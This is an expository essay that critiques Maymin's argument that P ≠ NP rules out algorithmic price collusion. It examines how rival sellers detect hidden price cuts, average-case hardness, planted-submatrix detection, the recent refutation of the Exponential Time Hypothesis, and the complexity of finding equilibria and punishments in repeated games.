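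Maymin's argument assumes that P ≠ NP and that Assumption 6 holds. Each firm can gain by cutting its price slightly, and according to Lemma 6, there is a profitable deviation that no fast algorithm can distinguish from compliance. That deviation goes unpunished, so the threat of punishment deters nobody, and Maymin concludes that the competitive outcome is the only equilibrium left.

An older result, from *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (Maymin, 2009), has the opposite form. Maymin argued that past prices contain unexploited patterns unless P = NP, because a trader who can buy, sell or stay out at each of n price movements has 3ⁿ possible strategies and can test any one quickly, but not all of them. Combining the two results, Maymin concludes that no market can be both informationally efficient and competitive. By "competitive", Maymin means that prices equal marginal cost.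 Theorem 5 instead concerns the Nash price, which is 5.33 in the example market, where the unit cost is 1.

In the model, progress in AI lets firms solve larger detection problems. Proposition 9 describes three regimes that depend on the capacity of the weakest firm. Below one threshold, no firm can detect cheating and prices are competitive. Above a higher threshold, every firm can detect it and prices reach the joint-profit level. In between, firms notice large cuts but not small ones, and prices swing between the competitive and joint-profit levels, with occasional price wars. Proposition 11 allows for imperfect detection. If a fast program classifies behavior correctly with a probability α above one half, patient firms can secure at least a share α of the maximum joint profit.

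Nobody seems to have published a rebuttal, but most of the argument's steps have gaps, which a reader can find using the paper's own definitions and the example market.

### Posted prices already reveal a cut

Assumption 3 makes every price public, but the firms must set the collusive prices without knowing the demand state. Maymin's two-state example illustrates this once its prices are corrected. Demand strength is either 10 or 4. If the firms knew which, the price that maximises joint profit would be 10.5 in the strong state and 4.5 in the weak one. Since they don't, they maximise expected profit, which depends only on the average strength of 7, and charge 7.5. A firm can then check whether a rival has complied by seeing whether its posted price is 7.5, without knowing anything about demand.

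This is also true with a billion demand states. Comparing two lists of a million prices takes a million steps, which is trivial for a computer. The data that supposedly conceal a firm's deviation in Lemma 6 include the price that firm charged. If each firm earns more at the joint-profit prices than under competition, patient firms can sustain those prices with a grim trigger based on posted prices, whether or not P equals NP. The claim that collusion fails when P ≠ NP is therefore false for the market Maymin describes.

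The proof of that lemma treats the collusive price as varying with the demand state, although a footnote describes the states as unobserved. If the sellers in the example market learned the state before setting prices, they would charge 9.5 when *a* is 9 and 5.5 when it is 5. Maymin considers a deviation to a weighted average of such prices, for instance 8, arguing that it could arise from compliance in some other state. But a complying seller never charges 8. And if there is only one collusive price, any weighted average equals that price, so the lemma produces no deviation.

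Monitoring would be harder if a seller knew the state and its rival didn't. A price of 5.5 could then mean compliance in a weak market or cheating in a strong one. The sellers could avoid the problem by charging 7.5 in every state, but each would then earn 21.13 on average, compared with 23.13 from prices that follow demand.

Maymin partly anticipates this objection in Section 8.3, conceding that sellers might follow a simple rule such as matching the industry leader's price, but replies that a complex market has no obvious price to follow. That makes it harder to find a collusive price, not to notice departures from it, and sellers can get around the difficulty. Suppose they all start at competitive prices and raise every price by 5 per cent. When firms sell substitutes, a small enough common rise benefits all of them. Raising its own prices slightly barely reduces a firm's profit, because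 they were already optimal, and its rivals' increases bring it customers. In the example market, each seller's profit rises from 18.78 to 19.32. Nobody has to solve an optimisation problem, and sellers can see from the price lists who has not joined in.

### Impossible records are not evidence of cheating

A separate problem with the NP-hardness proof is that prices have no effect on demand in the markets it constructs, so a firm there has no reason to cut its price. No demand state explains the earlier record in which all eight products sold, so under the formal definition some firm must have deviated. But sales depend only on x, y and z, so a price cut could not have sold the eighth product either. The record is either impossible or the result of noise.

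The assumptions about the number of states don't make detection hard either. Assumption 4 requires at least NK + 1 states, so two sellers with one product each can satisfy it with three states, which either seller could check by hand. Detection is hard only if the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the market's description. Maymin concedes that firms can collude by brute-force search where they can list the states.

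### Assumption 6 is much stronger than P ≠ NP

P ≠ NP implies only that every fast algorithm for the detection problem fails on some inputs. Assumption 6 is stronger, as Maymin acknowledges, because it requires every fast algorithm to be nearly useless on the inputs that one particular market produces. Nobody has derived hardness of that kind from P ≠ NP, so the "if and only if" in the paper's title does not follow. If P ≠ NP but Assumption 6 is false, the theorem has no implications for prices.

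Maymin defends the assumption in Remark 1 by arguing that it holds generically, except in markets whose demand has special structure. But NP-hard problems can be easy on typical inputs. In random 3-SAT lists with fewer than about 3.5 conditions per variable, a fast algorithm nearly always finds values that satisfy every condition. With more than about 4.5 conditions per variable, hardly any list is satisfiable, so a program that always answers "unsatisfiable" is nearly always right. Known algorithms fail only on lists in a narrow range between these figures.

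A program's probability of success also depends on which records it has to judge. In a collusive equilibrium every seller complies, so a program that always reports compliance is right every time, even if it never reads the data. To avoid this, the assumption would have to be that no fast program, given a mix of records of compliance and records of cheating, can tell them apart. Cryptographers call that condition computational indistinguishability. Lemma 6 takes this form, but its proof relies on noise rather than computational hardness.

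### Noise defeats fast and slow computers alike

Maymin assumes in the proof that sales are noisy enough for quantities not to reveal the deviation. If so, the obstacle is statistical. Suppose prices in the example market are hidden, and a seller treats a period as consistent with compliance if its sales lie within two standard deviations of either 5.25 or 1.25 units, the sales predicted by the two demand states. When everyone complies, about 98 per cent of periods pass this test. After the rival cuts its price to 5.875, 94 per cent still pass. The test takes only two subtractions, and a faster computer would not expose the cheat because the sales record could still be consistent with compliance.

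This also undermines the argument that P = NP makes collusion possible. An exact solution to the detection problem would clear most sellers who cheat of suspicion, and P = NP does not supply the identifiability conditions that Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin need. Maymin's formula for the lowest sufficient δ assumes that everybody sees deviations. It doesn't account for false alarms, which cost even very patient sellers part of the joint profit when they can observe only the trade index. P = NP may therefore not be enough for collusion when prices are hidden, and it isn't required when they are public.

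### Deterring a cheat without identifying one

Sellers who cannot correctly tell from a record whether someone cut prices may still be able to deter cheating. In Green and Porter's model, firms do this by starting a price war when the market price falls below a threshold, which is easy to check in a market of any size. Computational difficulty would protect competition only if a profitable cut barely changed the probability of any such easily computed signal. This condition is hard to meet, since a cut usually makes money by changing how much the sellers sell.

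Even if sellers cannot sustain the joint-profit price, they may be able to sustain a lower price that is still above the competitive one, as impatient sellers can in the example market. Maymin rules out such intermediate prices by assuming that sustaining them also requires solving the detection problem.

Another problem is that Theorem 5 concerns perfect public equilibria, a standard concept that places no limit on how long players can compute. Whether such an equilibrium exists in a given market depends on payoffs, signals and patience, and cannot depend on whether P equals NP. The theorem would need a definition of equilibrium restricted to strategies that fast programs can carry out.

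Maymin accepts part of this criticism in the remark after Proposition 11, acknowledging that NP-hardness does not protect competition if approximate detection is good enough. The proposition also needs correcting. The condition in its proof requires α to be at least 0.53 in the example market, although any α above one half is supposed to be enough when δ is close to 1. The threshold is higher because the condition treats a cheat who escapes detection as escaping for ever.

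*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gives a better calculation, in which a cheating seller risks detection in each period and innocent sellers never trigger a punishment. For the best cut in the example market, the minimum δ is 0.69 if sellers notice half of all cuts and 0.92 if they notice one in ten. Sufficiently patient sellers can sustain collusion with any positive chance of detection.

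False alarms make accuracy more important. Suppose a program is right with probability α whether the sellers comply or cheat, and the sellers respond to each period's result separately. Collusion enforced by price wars then leaves patient sellers better off than competition only if α is above about 0.68. Maymin's measure of success does not reflect this, because competitive profits in the example market are 89 per cent of what sellers would earn by maximising their joint profit. Competition therefore counts as "approximately collusive" for any α up to 0.89.

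Proposition 11 and Assumption 6 cannot apply to the same market, because the proposition requires a fast program that beats a coin toss by a fixed margin and the assumption rules one out. Maymin writes that AI systems already achieve values of α well above one half in real markets. If that is correct, the main theorem gives no assurance of competition in those markets.

### An easier problem for competitors

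The contrast between easy competition and hard collusion depends partly on what Maymin lets each side use. In Proposition 4, a competing firm uses expected demand, which is averaged over all the states. Colluding firms could use the same average. In the example market, averaging replaces *a* with 7, and a single linear equation then gives either the competitive or the joint-profit price. With linear demand and a thousand products, each price list is the solution to a system of linear equations, which a computer can find in polynomial time. The strategy problem is therefore easy for the kind of demand in Maymin's example.

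The same is true of logit demand, a standard model of how customers choose among products. A cartel's joint problem is that of a single firm that owns every product. Researchers have found that this firm's profit is concave in its market shares, and shares determine prices, so the joint problem is easy when the firm chooses shares. *Constrained Pricing under Finite Mixtures of Logit* (2026) traces the research on this problem back to a 1996 counterexample, which showed that profit is not even quasiconcave in prices. An algorithm that keeps adjusting prices towards higher profit may thus stop at the wrong ones. The counterexample also undermines Maymin's description of the competing firm's problem as convex.

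This method generally fails if customers fall into several groups with different logit demand. Finding the best collusive prices may then be hard, but a competing firm with many products faces the same kind of problem when it sets its own prices.

If nobody can average demand this easily, even P = NP might not be enough for the colluders. To check that a price list earns a given expected profit, a firm must add up profits over every demand state, and there may be exponentially many. Maymin places the strategy problem in NP, but a firm has no obvious short piece of evidence for checking such a sum quickly.

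Sums of this kind belong with the counting problems known as #P, such as finding how many assignments satisfy a 3-SAT formula. Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that nobody knows whether #P functions can be computed in polynomial time, and that the whole polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that extends NP, reduces to #P. As far as anyone knows, a proof that P = NP would not make exact counting easy.

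P = NP would make approximate counting easy, as *stockmeyers approximate counting method* (2009) points out, and colluders hardly need exact figures. A firm that can simulate demand may not even need P = NP, because it can average its profit over a few thousand randomly drawn states. For a given spread of profits, the error depends on the number of draws, not the number of states. Choosing the best prices could still be hard, but the firms only need prices that are more profitable than competitive ones.

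### More computing power is not P = NP

A firm with more computing power can solve larger detection problems whether or not P equals NP, so the regimes in Proposition 9 do not depend on the answer. Fortnow remarks in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that even if P ≠ NP, SAT solvers and neural networks could still handle the problems people care about. Conversely, P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use.

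A theoretical advance may change little in practice, as with the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* that the algorithm will never beat conflict-driven clause learning, an established method for solving SAT problems. It also brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

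Greater computing capacity therefore matters only when the data contain evidence of cheating that sellers cannot yet extract. It adds little if a seller can read its rival's price directly, or if the data are too noisy for any test to detect a price cut.

Proposition 10 extends the argument to markets where only some firms have powerful AI. Those firms collude and earn monopoly profits, while the others earn competitive returns. This leaves out the benefit that outsiders get from their rivals' high prices. Suppose there are three sellers, each with average sales of

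7 − own price + 0.25 × (sum of the other two prices)

and a unit cost of 1. The Nash price is again 5.33, with a profit of 18.78 each. If two of them maximise their combined profit and the third gives its best reply, the pair charge 6.09 and earn 19.41 each. The outsider charges 5.52 and earns 20.45. The firm without AI earns the most.

### When computation could still matter

Detection could become a computational problem if sellers hid their prices and demand depended on many unknown conditions. The 3-SAT construction can be repaired for this case. Suppose each product has a different seller, prices are secret, and a product sells if its condition holds or its seller has cut the price. If all eight products sell, someone must have cheated. For longer lists of conditions, deciding whether a sales record proves cheating is as hard as 3-SAT, so detecting secret cuts exactly is NP-hard in the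 worst case.

Even in this market, a rival could catch a persistent cheat by counting how often its product sells. If x, y and z are each true in half of all weeks, independently of one another and of earlier weeks, a product offered at the agreed price goes unsold in one week out of eight on average. The chance that it sells 35 weeks in a row is less than 1 per cent. A rival who sees such a run has good reason to suspect a price cut, without searching through the demand states.

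Part of Maymin's argument holds under stronger conditions. Suppose that all sellers set their prices with polynomial-time programs, and that a seller can make some profitable price cut that leaves data no such program can distinguish from the data under compliance. Then rivals' later prices can hardly depend on whether the seller made the cut. The seller keeps its gain and loses almost nothing afterwards, so no threat of punishment can deter it. This reasoning requires a market where a price cut can win customers without changing any pattern in the data that a fast program could find, but it doesn't use NP-hardness.

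## What would make a price cut undetectable by computation?

Computational limits alone hide a profitable price cut if a seller with unlimited computing power could tell it from compliance, but no fast program could do so using the same data. If even unlimited computing power would not help, the obstacle is low detectability caused by noise.

### Computational indistinguishability

Halpern and colleagues, whose players use encryption to coordinate punishments in secret, define computational indistinguishability for two sequences of probability distributions. Let Xₙ be the distribution of sales records in a market of size n when everyone complies, and Yₙ the distribution when one seller cuts its price. A distinguisher D is a randomised polynomial-time program that reads a record and outputs 1 to raise an alarm. The two sequences are computationally indistinguishable if every D satisfies

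|Pr[D(Xₙ) = 1] − Pr[D(Yₙ) = 1]| ≤ ε(n)

for some negligible function ε, meaning one that eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every constant c.

The left-hand side is the program's advantage. A program that always reports compliance has an advantage of zero because it never raises an alarm, although it could score perfectly under Maymin's Assumption 6. A program that raises an alarm whenever the trade index is weak has an advantage of 0.2, because a cut raises the chance of a weak index by 20 percentage points.

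The advantage has to be negligible, not just small, because patient sellers can use a small one. In the example market, the best cut gains 2.64 once, and a permanent return to the Nash price costs 2.35 in every later period. The threat of that price war deters the cut if cutting raises the probability of war by at least 1.125 × (1 − δ)/δ. This is 1.1 percentage points when δ is 0.99 and about a hundredth of a point when δ is 0.9999. False alarms may still make such a scheme unprofitable, even though it would punish the cut.

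### Five possible worlds

P ≠ NP concerns only the worst case. For a price cut to be undetectable by computation, fast programs must fail on typical inputs, and the cheating seller must be able to produce such inputs. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that differ in these respects, and nobody has proved which one we live in.

- **Algorithmica:** P = NP, or something close enough that fast programs solve every NP problem.
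- **Heuristica:** P ≠ NP, but hard inputs are so rare that hardly anyone comes across one.
- **Pessiland:** Some NP problems are hard on typical inputs, but nobody can generate a hard problem together with its solution.
- **Minicrypt:** One-way functions exist. These are easy to compute and hard to reverse on typical inputs, which is enough for secret-key encryption, but public-key encryption is impossible.
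- **Cryptomania:** Public-key encryption is possible too.

Maymin's theorem separates Algorithmica from the other four worlds, but a cheating seller needs more than P ≠ NP. It must be able to create data with a pattern its rivals cannot find, much as someone can multiply two large primes and publish only the product. Oded Goldreich proved in 1990 that if two kinds of data are easy to generate, statistically far apart and computationally indistinguishable, then pseudorandom generators exist, which is equivalent to the existence of one-way functions. If sellers use fast pricing programs and a computer can simulate demand quickly, records of compliance and of cheating are both easy to generate. In that case, a price cut hidden only by computational difficulty is possible only in Minicrypt or Cryptomania, the two worlds with one-way functions.

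Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow describes AI as bringing the practical benefits of P = NP without breaking cryptography. If that continues, a price cut will stay hidden only where finding it is like breaking a code.

### Tampered financial products

The one developed economic model of this kind concerns financial products. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) begins with an artificial example in which a seller multiplies two large numbers and prints the 1,000-digit product in a contract. The contract pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of a factor. The seller can estimate what the contract is worth, but to do the same, a buyer would have to factor the number, which no computer can do in a plausible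 time.

Their main result is that sellers can achieve something similar with collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), whose payoffs depend on how many loans in a pool default. In the model, the seller owns loans in N classes. A class might be mortgages from one region to borrowers with similar credit scores. Loans in a good class default with probability one half, and loans in a "lemon" class always default. There are up to 2n lemon classes, and only the seller knows which they are. The seller builds M products, each from D loans in different classes. In the simplest version, a product pays a fixed amount unless too many of its loans default.

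Suppose D is 400 and a product pays unless more than 230 loans default. Without lemons, 200 default on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so the product fails about one time in a thousand. If the seller puts 100 lemons into it, 250 loans default on average and it fails about 99 per cent of the time. The seller does best by concentrating its lemons in some of the products, a group Arora and colleagues call a booby trap, and keeping them out of the rest.

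The buyer's problem can be drawn as a network with a point for each product and each loan class, and a line joining the two if the product contains a loan from that class. The booby trap is a planted dense subgraph, a group of products and classes with more lines between them than chance would produce. The buyer sees the whole network but not which classes are lemons. With unlimited computing power, it could check every set of 2n classes and rule out a trap, because such dense groups almost never arise by chance. If 100 of 1,000 classes are lemons, there are more than 10¹³⁹ sets to check. Arora and colleagues assume that, for suitable sizes, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell a network with a randomly planted trap from a random network with any fixed advantage over guessing. This average-case assumption is consistent with the best algorithms they knew of.

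The buyer's loss here is the fall in expected payoff when there are 2n lemon classes and the seller places them as profitably as possible. The table gives its approximate size, ignoring constant factors. The figures in brackets are for four times as many classes as products and 400 loans per product.

| What the buyer buys | Loss if it can rule out a trap | Loss if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | n | n |
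| All-or-nothing CDOs | n × N/(M√D) (0.2n) | n × √(N/M) (2n) |
| CDOs in which the seller bears the first losses | n × N/(MD) (0.01n) | n × √(N/(MD)) (0.1n) |

A buyer of all-or-nothing CDOs who cannot search for traps loses more than it would by buying the loans directly. With all-or-nothing CDOs built from other CDOs, the loss rises from almost nothing to N/4, which is half of what all the loans would be worth if none were lemons.

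The seller can hide the trap because setting it only involves rearranging loans. The seller can keep the number of products that draw on each class close to normal, so buyers can't detect the trap in advance with simple counts. After the loans default, buyers notice the low payoffs, but in some versions of the model they still can't prove tampering.

### A price cut shows up in rivals' sales

If a seller profits from a price cut by taking sales from its rivals, it cannot keep the simple counts normal. This objection follows from the definition of indistinguishability, though nobody seems to have published it.

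Suppose a rival's sales lie between 0 and 10 units and a price cut lowers their average by 0.81. In each period the rival's program draws a random number between 0 and 10 and raises an alarm if sales are below it. The cut raises the probability of an alarm by 8.1 percentage points. If sales can be at most B units and the average falls by s, the probability rises by s/B, which is this crude program's advantage. As long as B grows no faster than a polynomial in n, the advantage is negligible only if s is negligible.

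The same test works on profits, so a cut that no fast program can detect costs each rival a negligible amount. If the cut noticeably raises the cheating seller's profit, it also raises the sellers' combined profit, which means the original price was not the joint-profit price. So when sellers see their own sales and charge the joint-profit price, a cut that earns a noticeable gain cannot be computationally indistinguishable from compliance. The cut that Maymin posits in Lemma 6 therefore cannot earn a noticeable gain at the joint-profit price, even if one-way functions exist.

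A seller might gain new customers instead of taking its rivals'. In the example market, a cut takes half of its extra sales from the rival. If the rival's price had a tenth of its present effect on demand (0.05 instead of 0.5), the rival would lose very little. But the sellers would also have little reason to collude, because they benefit from colluding only when their price cuts hurt each other. The Nash price would be 4.10 and the joint-profit price 4.18, and colluding would raise profits by less than 0.1 per cent.

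The losses from a price cut may also be spread across many rivals. If a cut takes the same total amount from 100 rivals instead of one, each loses a hundredth as much and, assuming its sales are equally noisy, needs 10,000 times as many periods to notice. That could make detection hopeless in practice. But the limit is statistical rather than computational, and the rivals would overcome it by pooling their records.

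### Discounts hidden in a small block

Computation could matter more if a seller gave secret discounts to a few customers on a few products. A rival's total sales would hardly change, but its losses would be obvious to anyone who knew which customers and products to check. Statisticians study a similar problem called planted-submatrix detection. Their work is not about prices, so applying it to discounts is an inference.

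Ma and Wu (2013), in *Computational barriers in minimax submatrix detection*, consider a table with p rows and p columns, filled with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. It may also contain a hidden block of k rows and k columns in which every cell's average is higher by at least λ. For pricing, let the rows be customers, the columns products, and each cell the shortfall in a rival's sales. The rival can look for the block in several ways:

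- It can add up all the cells, which works if λ is much larger than p/k².
- It can look at the largest cell, which works if λ is above about 2√(log p).
- It can add up every possible k × k block and look at the largest total. This scan works if λ is above about 2√(log(p/k)/k).

Adding up the cells or finding the largest one takes a single pass through the table, but the scan has to check an enormous number of blocks. Ma and Wu proved that if k grows faster than p^(2/3), a linear-time test is as good as any other, up to a constant factor. If k grows more slowly, the scan can detect signals that no polynomial-time test detects reliably, provided the planted clique hypothesis is true. A clique is a group of points in a network that are all linked to one another. The hypothesis is that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect a clique hidden in a random network if the clique's size is well below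 the square root of the number of points.

Suppose a seller offers 10,000 products to 10,000 customers. A competitor secretly discounts 50 products for 50 customers, which lowers the seller's sales by one standard deviation in each cell of a 2,500-cell block. The seller's total sales fall by only a quarter of their standard deviation. The largest shortfall in any one cell of the block is about 4.5 standard deviations, less than the 5.7 that chance produces somewhere among all 100 million cells. But the block's total is 50 standard deviations below normal, and chance is unlikely to push any block of that size beyond about 35. Checking every block of that size would therefore expose the cheating in a single period, but there are 10²⁷¹ of them, too many to check. Cleverer searches check far fewer, but the known ones still take more than polynomial time.

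The victim can detect cheating much more reliably by waiting. If the same customers keep getting the discounts, the noise in each cell averages out, and after nine periods looking for the largest cell catches the cheat about nine times in ten, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The cheat could pick new customers and products every period, but total sales would still reveal the discounts after about 137 periods, with similar error rates. With the example market's gains and punishments, waiting 137 periods instead of one would raise the δ needed for collusion from 0.53 to 0.995, ignoring false alarms. Computational limits would therefore prevent collusion among fairly impatient sellers, but not among sellers who reprice daily.

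They would also protect only a small part of the market. A block with fewer than p^(2/3) customers and products covers at most about 0.2 per cent of the table when p is 10,000, and a smaller share of larger tables.

The shape of the hidden pattern also matters. In *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems*, Choi, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) find no gap between fast tests and the best possible test when the signal is on an arbitrary set of a network's links or on all the links of one point. By analogy, discounts scattered over unrelated sales form no pattern that a longer search could find, and a rival can find a discount given to one customer on every product by checking each customer in turn. Hiding several cliques leaves a gap, but the total becomes easier to detect in proportion to the number of cliques.

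The evidence for these computational limits is incomplete. Choi and colleagues show that tests based on low-degree polynomials of the data fail, but only conjecture that all other fast tests do too. They acknowledge counterexamples to the conjecture's general form, including one from 2026, but argue that the ones they examined do not fit their model. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) describes a sharp threshold for planted dense subgraphs, but that threshold also applies only to low-degree polynomials.

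### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

One well-known hardness assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has already failed. Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some inputs with n variables. In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm of October 2026 as a polynomial times 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))), which is below 2^(cn) for every c above zero once n is large enough. The other refutation is Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model found its core algorithm on 16 October without human input.

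Because the reduction from 3-SAT to Maymin's detection problem creates only one hidden fact per variable, a program can now check the resulting sales record against all 2ⁿ demand states in subexponential time. Both algorithms also count solutions, so they can find how many demand states explain the record and, if all states are equally likely, how probable the record is. One can therefore no longer argue that sellers need exponential time to check these records.

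The detection problem is still NP-hard, because the reduction does not use the hypothesis, and P versus NP remains open. Sellers also cannot check realistic records any faster. Ignoring the unknown constant and using base-2 logarithms, the factor that multiplies n in the exponent is still 0.97 for a million hidden facts and 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰. According to Fortnow, subexponential algorithms for every NP problem would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, which OpenAI's algorithm does not come close to doing.

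Fortnow also points out that results derived from the Exponential Time Hypothesis have lost their support but may still be true. One such result is that finding a clique of k points in a network of n points takes roughly nᵏ steps in the worst case. The planted clique hypothesis did not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns typical random networks, and researchers already knew how to find planted cliques in about n^(log n) steps, which is far less than exponential.

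AI has also proved new hardness results. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a proof that it is NP-hard to approximate minimum vertex cover, the problem inside Maymin's punishment problem, within any fixed factor below two. This is a worst-case result, and none of the collection's headings concerns planted cliques or planted dense subgraphs.

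## How hard is it to find an equilibrium, a punishment or a profitable deviation?

Besides noticing price cuts, sellers in a repeated game need to work out a plan and a punishment, and a seller tempted to cheat needs to work out whether a cut would be profitable. Computer scientists have mostly studied these problems under perfect monitoring, so any difficulty they found comes from the calculation rather than from missing evidence.

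### Two players

With two players, an equilibrium is easy to find. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, gave a fast algorithm for games in which each player cares only about its average payoff over infinitely many rounds. Andersen and Conitzer describe how such an algorithm follows from the folk theorem. It first computes each player's minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the other player can hold it to. This is quick because it only requires solving zero-sum games, which linear programming can do. The algorithm then looks for a mixture of outcomes that gives both players more than their minimax payoffs. The players cycle through those outcomes, and each threatens to minimax the other if the other deviates.

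Suppose the sellers in the example market choose from a list of fifteen prices that includes 0, 4 and 7.5. The payoff table then has 225 entries, and a program can use it to find that each seller's minimax payoff is 9 and that total profit is highest when both charge 7.5. Since only the long-run average counts, a one-period gain from cheating does not raise a seller's payoff, and there is no minimum δ to calculate.

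Finding a Nash equilibrium of a single round can be harder. It is easy in the example market, where best replies converge to 5.33, but for two-player payoff tables in general it is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. These are search problems in which a solution must exist because a path with one end must have another, although the path may be too long to follow.

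### A third player

*The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) showed that repetition no longer makes finding an equilibrium easier once there are three players. The proof adds an extra player to any single-round game, called a "kibitzer" after the word for an onlooker who gives unwanted advice. In each round the kibitzer names one of the original players and an action that player could have chosen. The player then pays the kibitzer whatever it would have gained by choosing that action. These transfers are the only payoffs.

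Suppose the original game is the example market and both sellers charge 7.5. The kibitzer names one seller and the price 5.875, and collects 2.64 from that seller. If both charge 5.33, no recommendation earns the kibitzer anything. Each seller can avoid paying by playing its best reply to the other, and the kibitzer can avoid losses by recommending what a player is already doing. Since the transfers add up to zero, everyone's equilibrium payoff must be zero. The kibitzer could profit in any round where the original players were not at a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game, so they must play one in every round.

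An algorithm that solved three-player repeated games would therefore also solve two-player single-round games. Borgs and colleagues extend the argument to discounted payoffs and to approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating. They conclude that no algorithm can find even an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time unless randomised algorithms can solve every PPAD problem that fast. If randomised algorithms cannot do this, no efficient learning rule for general games with three or more players is always a best reply to itself, so a seller whose rivals all use such a rule might do better with a different one.

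They also proved that computing the harshest punishment is NP-hard, as Maymin's punishment problem is. In their construction, two punishers each pick a point in a network of n points and one of three colours. The third player, the target, wins 1 if it correctly guesses the point that one named punisher picked. It also wins 1 if the punishers' picks clash, meaning that they gave one point two colours or gave two linked points the same colour. If the whole network can be coloured without clashes, the punishers can pick points at random from such a colouring, and the target wins with probability 1/n. If it can't, the target can win with probability at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). Computing the minimax payoff precisely would therefore settle whether the network has such a colouring, which is an NP-hard question.

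For 100 points, the two probabilities are 1 per cent and about 1.003 per cent, so a punishment almost as harsh as the harshest one may be easy to find. In many markets the harshest punishment is obvious. When products are substitutes, a rival's lower price always hurts a seller, so the other sellers only need to charge the lowest prices they can. Sellers may not need the harshest punishment, since returning to the Nash price is often enough.

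### Punishment by encrypted message

Halpern and colleagues accept the proof by Borgs and colleagues but dispute that it makes equilibria hard to find in practice. The proof lets a cheat use any strategy, however much computation it takes, and the players' programs cannot remember private calculations from earlier rounds. Halpern and colleagues assume instead that every player, including the cheat, is a randomised polynomial-time program with memory. A set of such programs is an approximate equilibrium if no player could gain more than a small amount by switching to another such program. If secure public-key encryption exists, an algorithm can find one in polynomial time for any fixed number of sufficiently patient players. The strategy has three stages:

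1. The players repeat an agreed sequence of actions for as long as everyone follows it.
2. If one player deviates, the others generate encryption keys and broadcast the public ones through their moves. In a market, a price from the lower half of the list could stand for 0 and one from the upper half for 1. One punisher then picks a random number, called the seed, encrypts it for each of the others and sends it in the same way. The cheat sees every move but cannot read the seed.
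3. Each punisher feeds the seed into a pseudorandom function, whose output no fast program can tell from chance. They all get the same output and use it to coordinate a random punishment that holds the cheat to roughly its minimax payoff for ever.

A shared secret also makes the punishment easier to compute. In the colouring game, two punishers with the same seed can both pick the same random point in the same colour. Their picks never clash, so the target wins with probability 1/n on any network, and the punishers don't have to find a colouring. In general, linear programming finds the best coordinated punishment quickly.

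Halpern and colleagues prove that if some fast program could earn noticeably more than the minimax payoff during the punishment, it could be used to break the encryption or to tell the pseudorandom function from a random one. Computational hardness therefore supports cooperation here, because it keeps the cheat from working out the punishers' plans, whereas in Maymin's argument it prevents cooperation by making cheating hard to detect. The encryption exists only in Cryptomania, the last of Impagliazzo's five worlds.

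Broadcasting a 2,000-bit key takes 2,000 rounds. If a seller with the example market's profits could cheat and earn 23.77 in each of those rounds before falling to its minimax payoff of 9, the discount factor δ would have to be at least about 0.9991 to deter it. For sellers who change prices daily, that means an interest rate of at most about 37 per cent a year.

The equilibrium the algorithm finds need not be collusive. Halpern and colleagues take the agreed sequence from a correlated equilibrium of the single round, which is a lottery over joint actions that no player would want to deviate from after learning its own part. In the example market, both sellers charge 5.33 in the only such equilibrium. But the proof requires only that the sequence give each player at least its minimax payoff on average, so sellers could agree on 7.5 instead.

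Halpern and colleagues constructed a second, subgame-perfect version to avoid empty threats. In this version, the punishment lasts a fixed number of rounds, and the players then resume the sequence. Nobody penalises a player who fails to carry out the punishment, but that player gains little because the punishment is short compared with how far ahead patient players look. An approximate equilibrium tolerates such small gains.

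The second version also has to deal with lucky guesses. For every public key, some program already contains the matching secret key, even if nobody knows how to find it. A cheat using that program could predict the whole punishment. The players create new keys after every deviation so that a lucky guess works only once. A punisher who no longer has the seed in memory plays a fixed action until the punishment ends.

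### Working out whether cheating pays

A seller considering a price cut has to predict how its rivals will respond. Much of the research models the rivals as finite automata. An automaton has a limited number of states, an action for each state, and a rule for changing state according to what the others do. A grim trigger strategy needs two states, one for charging 7.5 and one for charging 5.33.

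Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, showed that a best response to known automata is easy to compute if the number of players is fixed, and difficult otherwise. It is difficult because the player must plan for every combination of its rivals' states. If each rival has ten states, two rivals have 100 combinations and ten rivals have ten billion.

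Uncertainty about a rival's strategy can make it hard to find a best response, even with only one rival. Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, considered a player who does not know which of several automata it faces. No polynomial-time method can find the best response in general, or even check whether a proposed response is the best. Both tasks become easy if the number of possible automata is known in advance. A seller in this position could learn more about its rival by trying a small price cut, but that might start a price war.

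The size of the cheat's own program also matters. Christos Papadimitriou studied this in 1992 for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, a survey by Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013), reports that a player can efficiently check whether its automaton is a best response only if that automaton is allowed at least as many states as its rival's. This makes a complicated punisher harder to exploit than a simple one.

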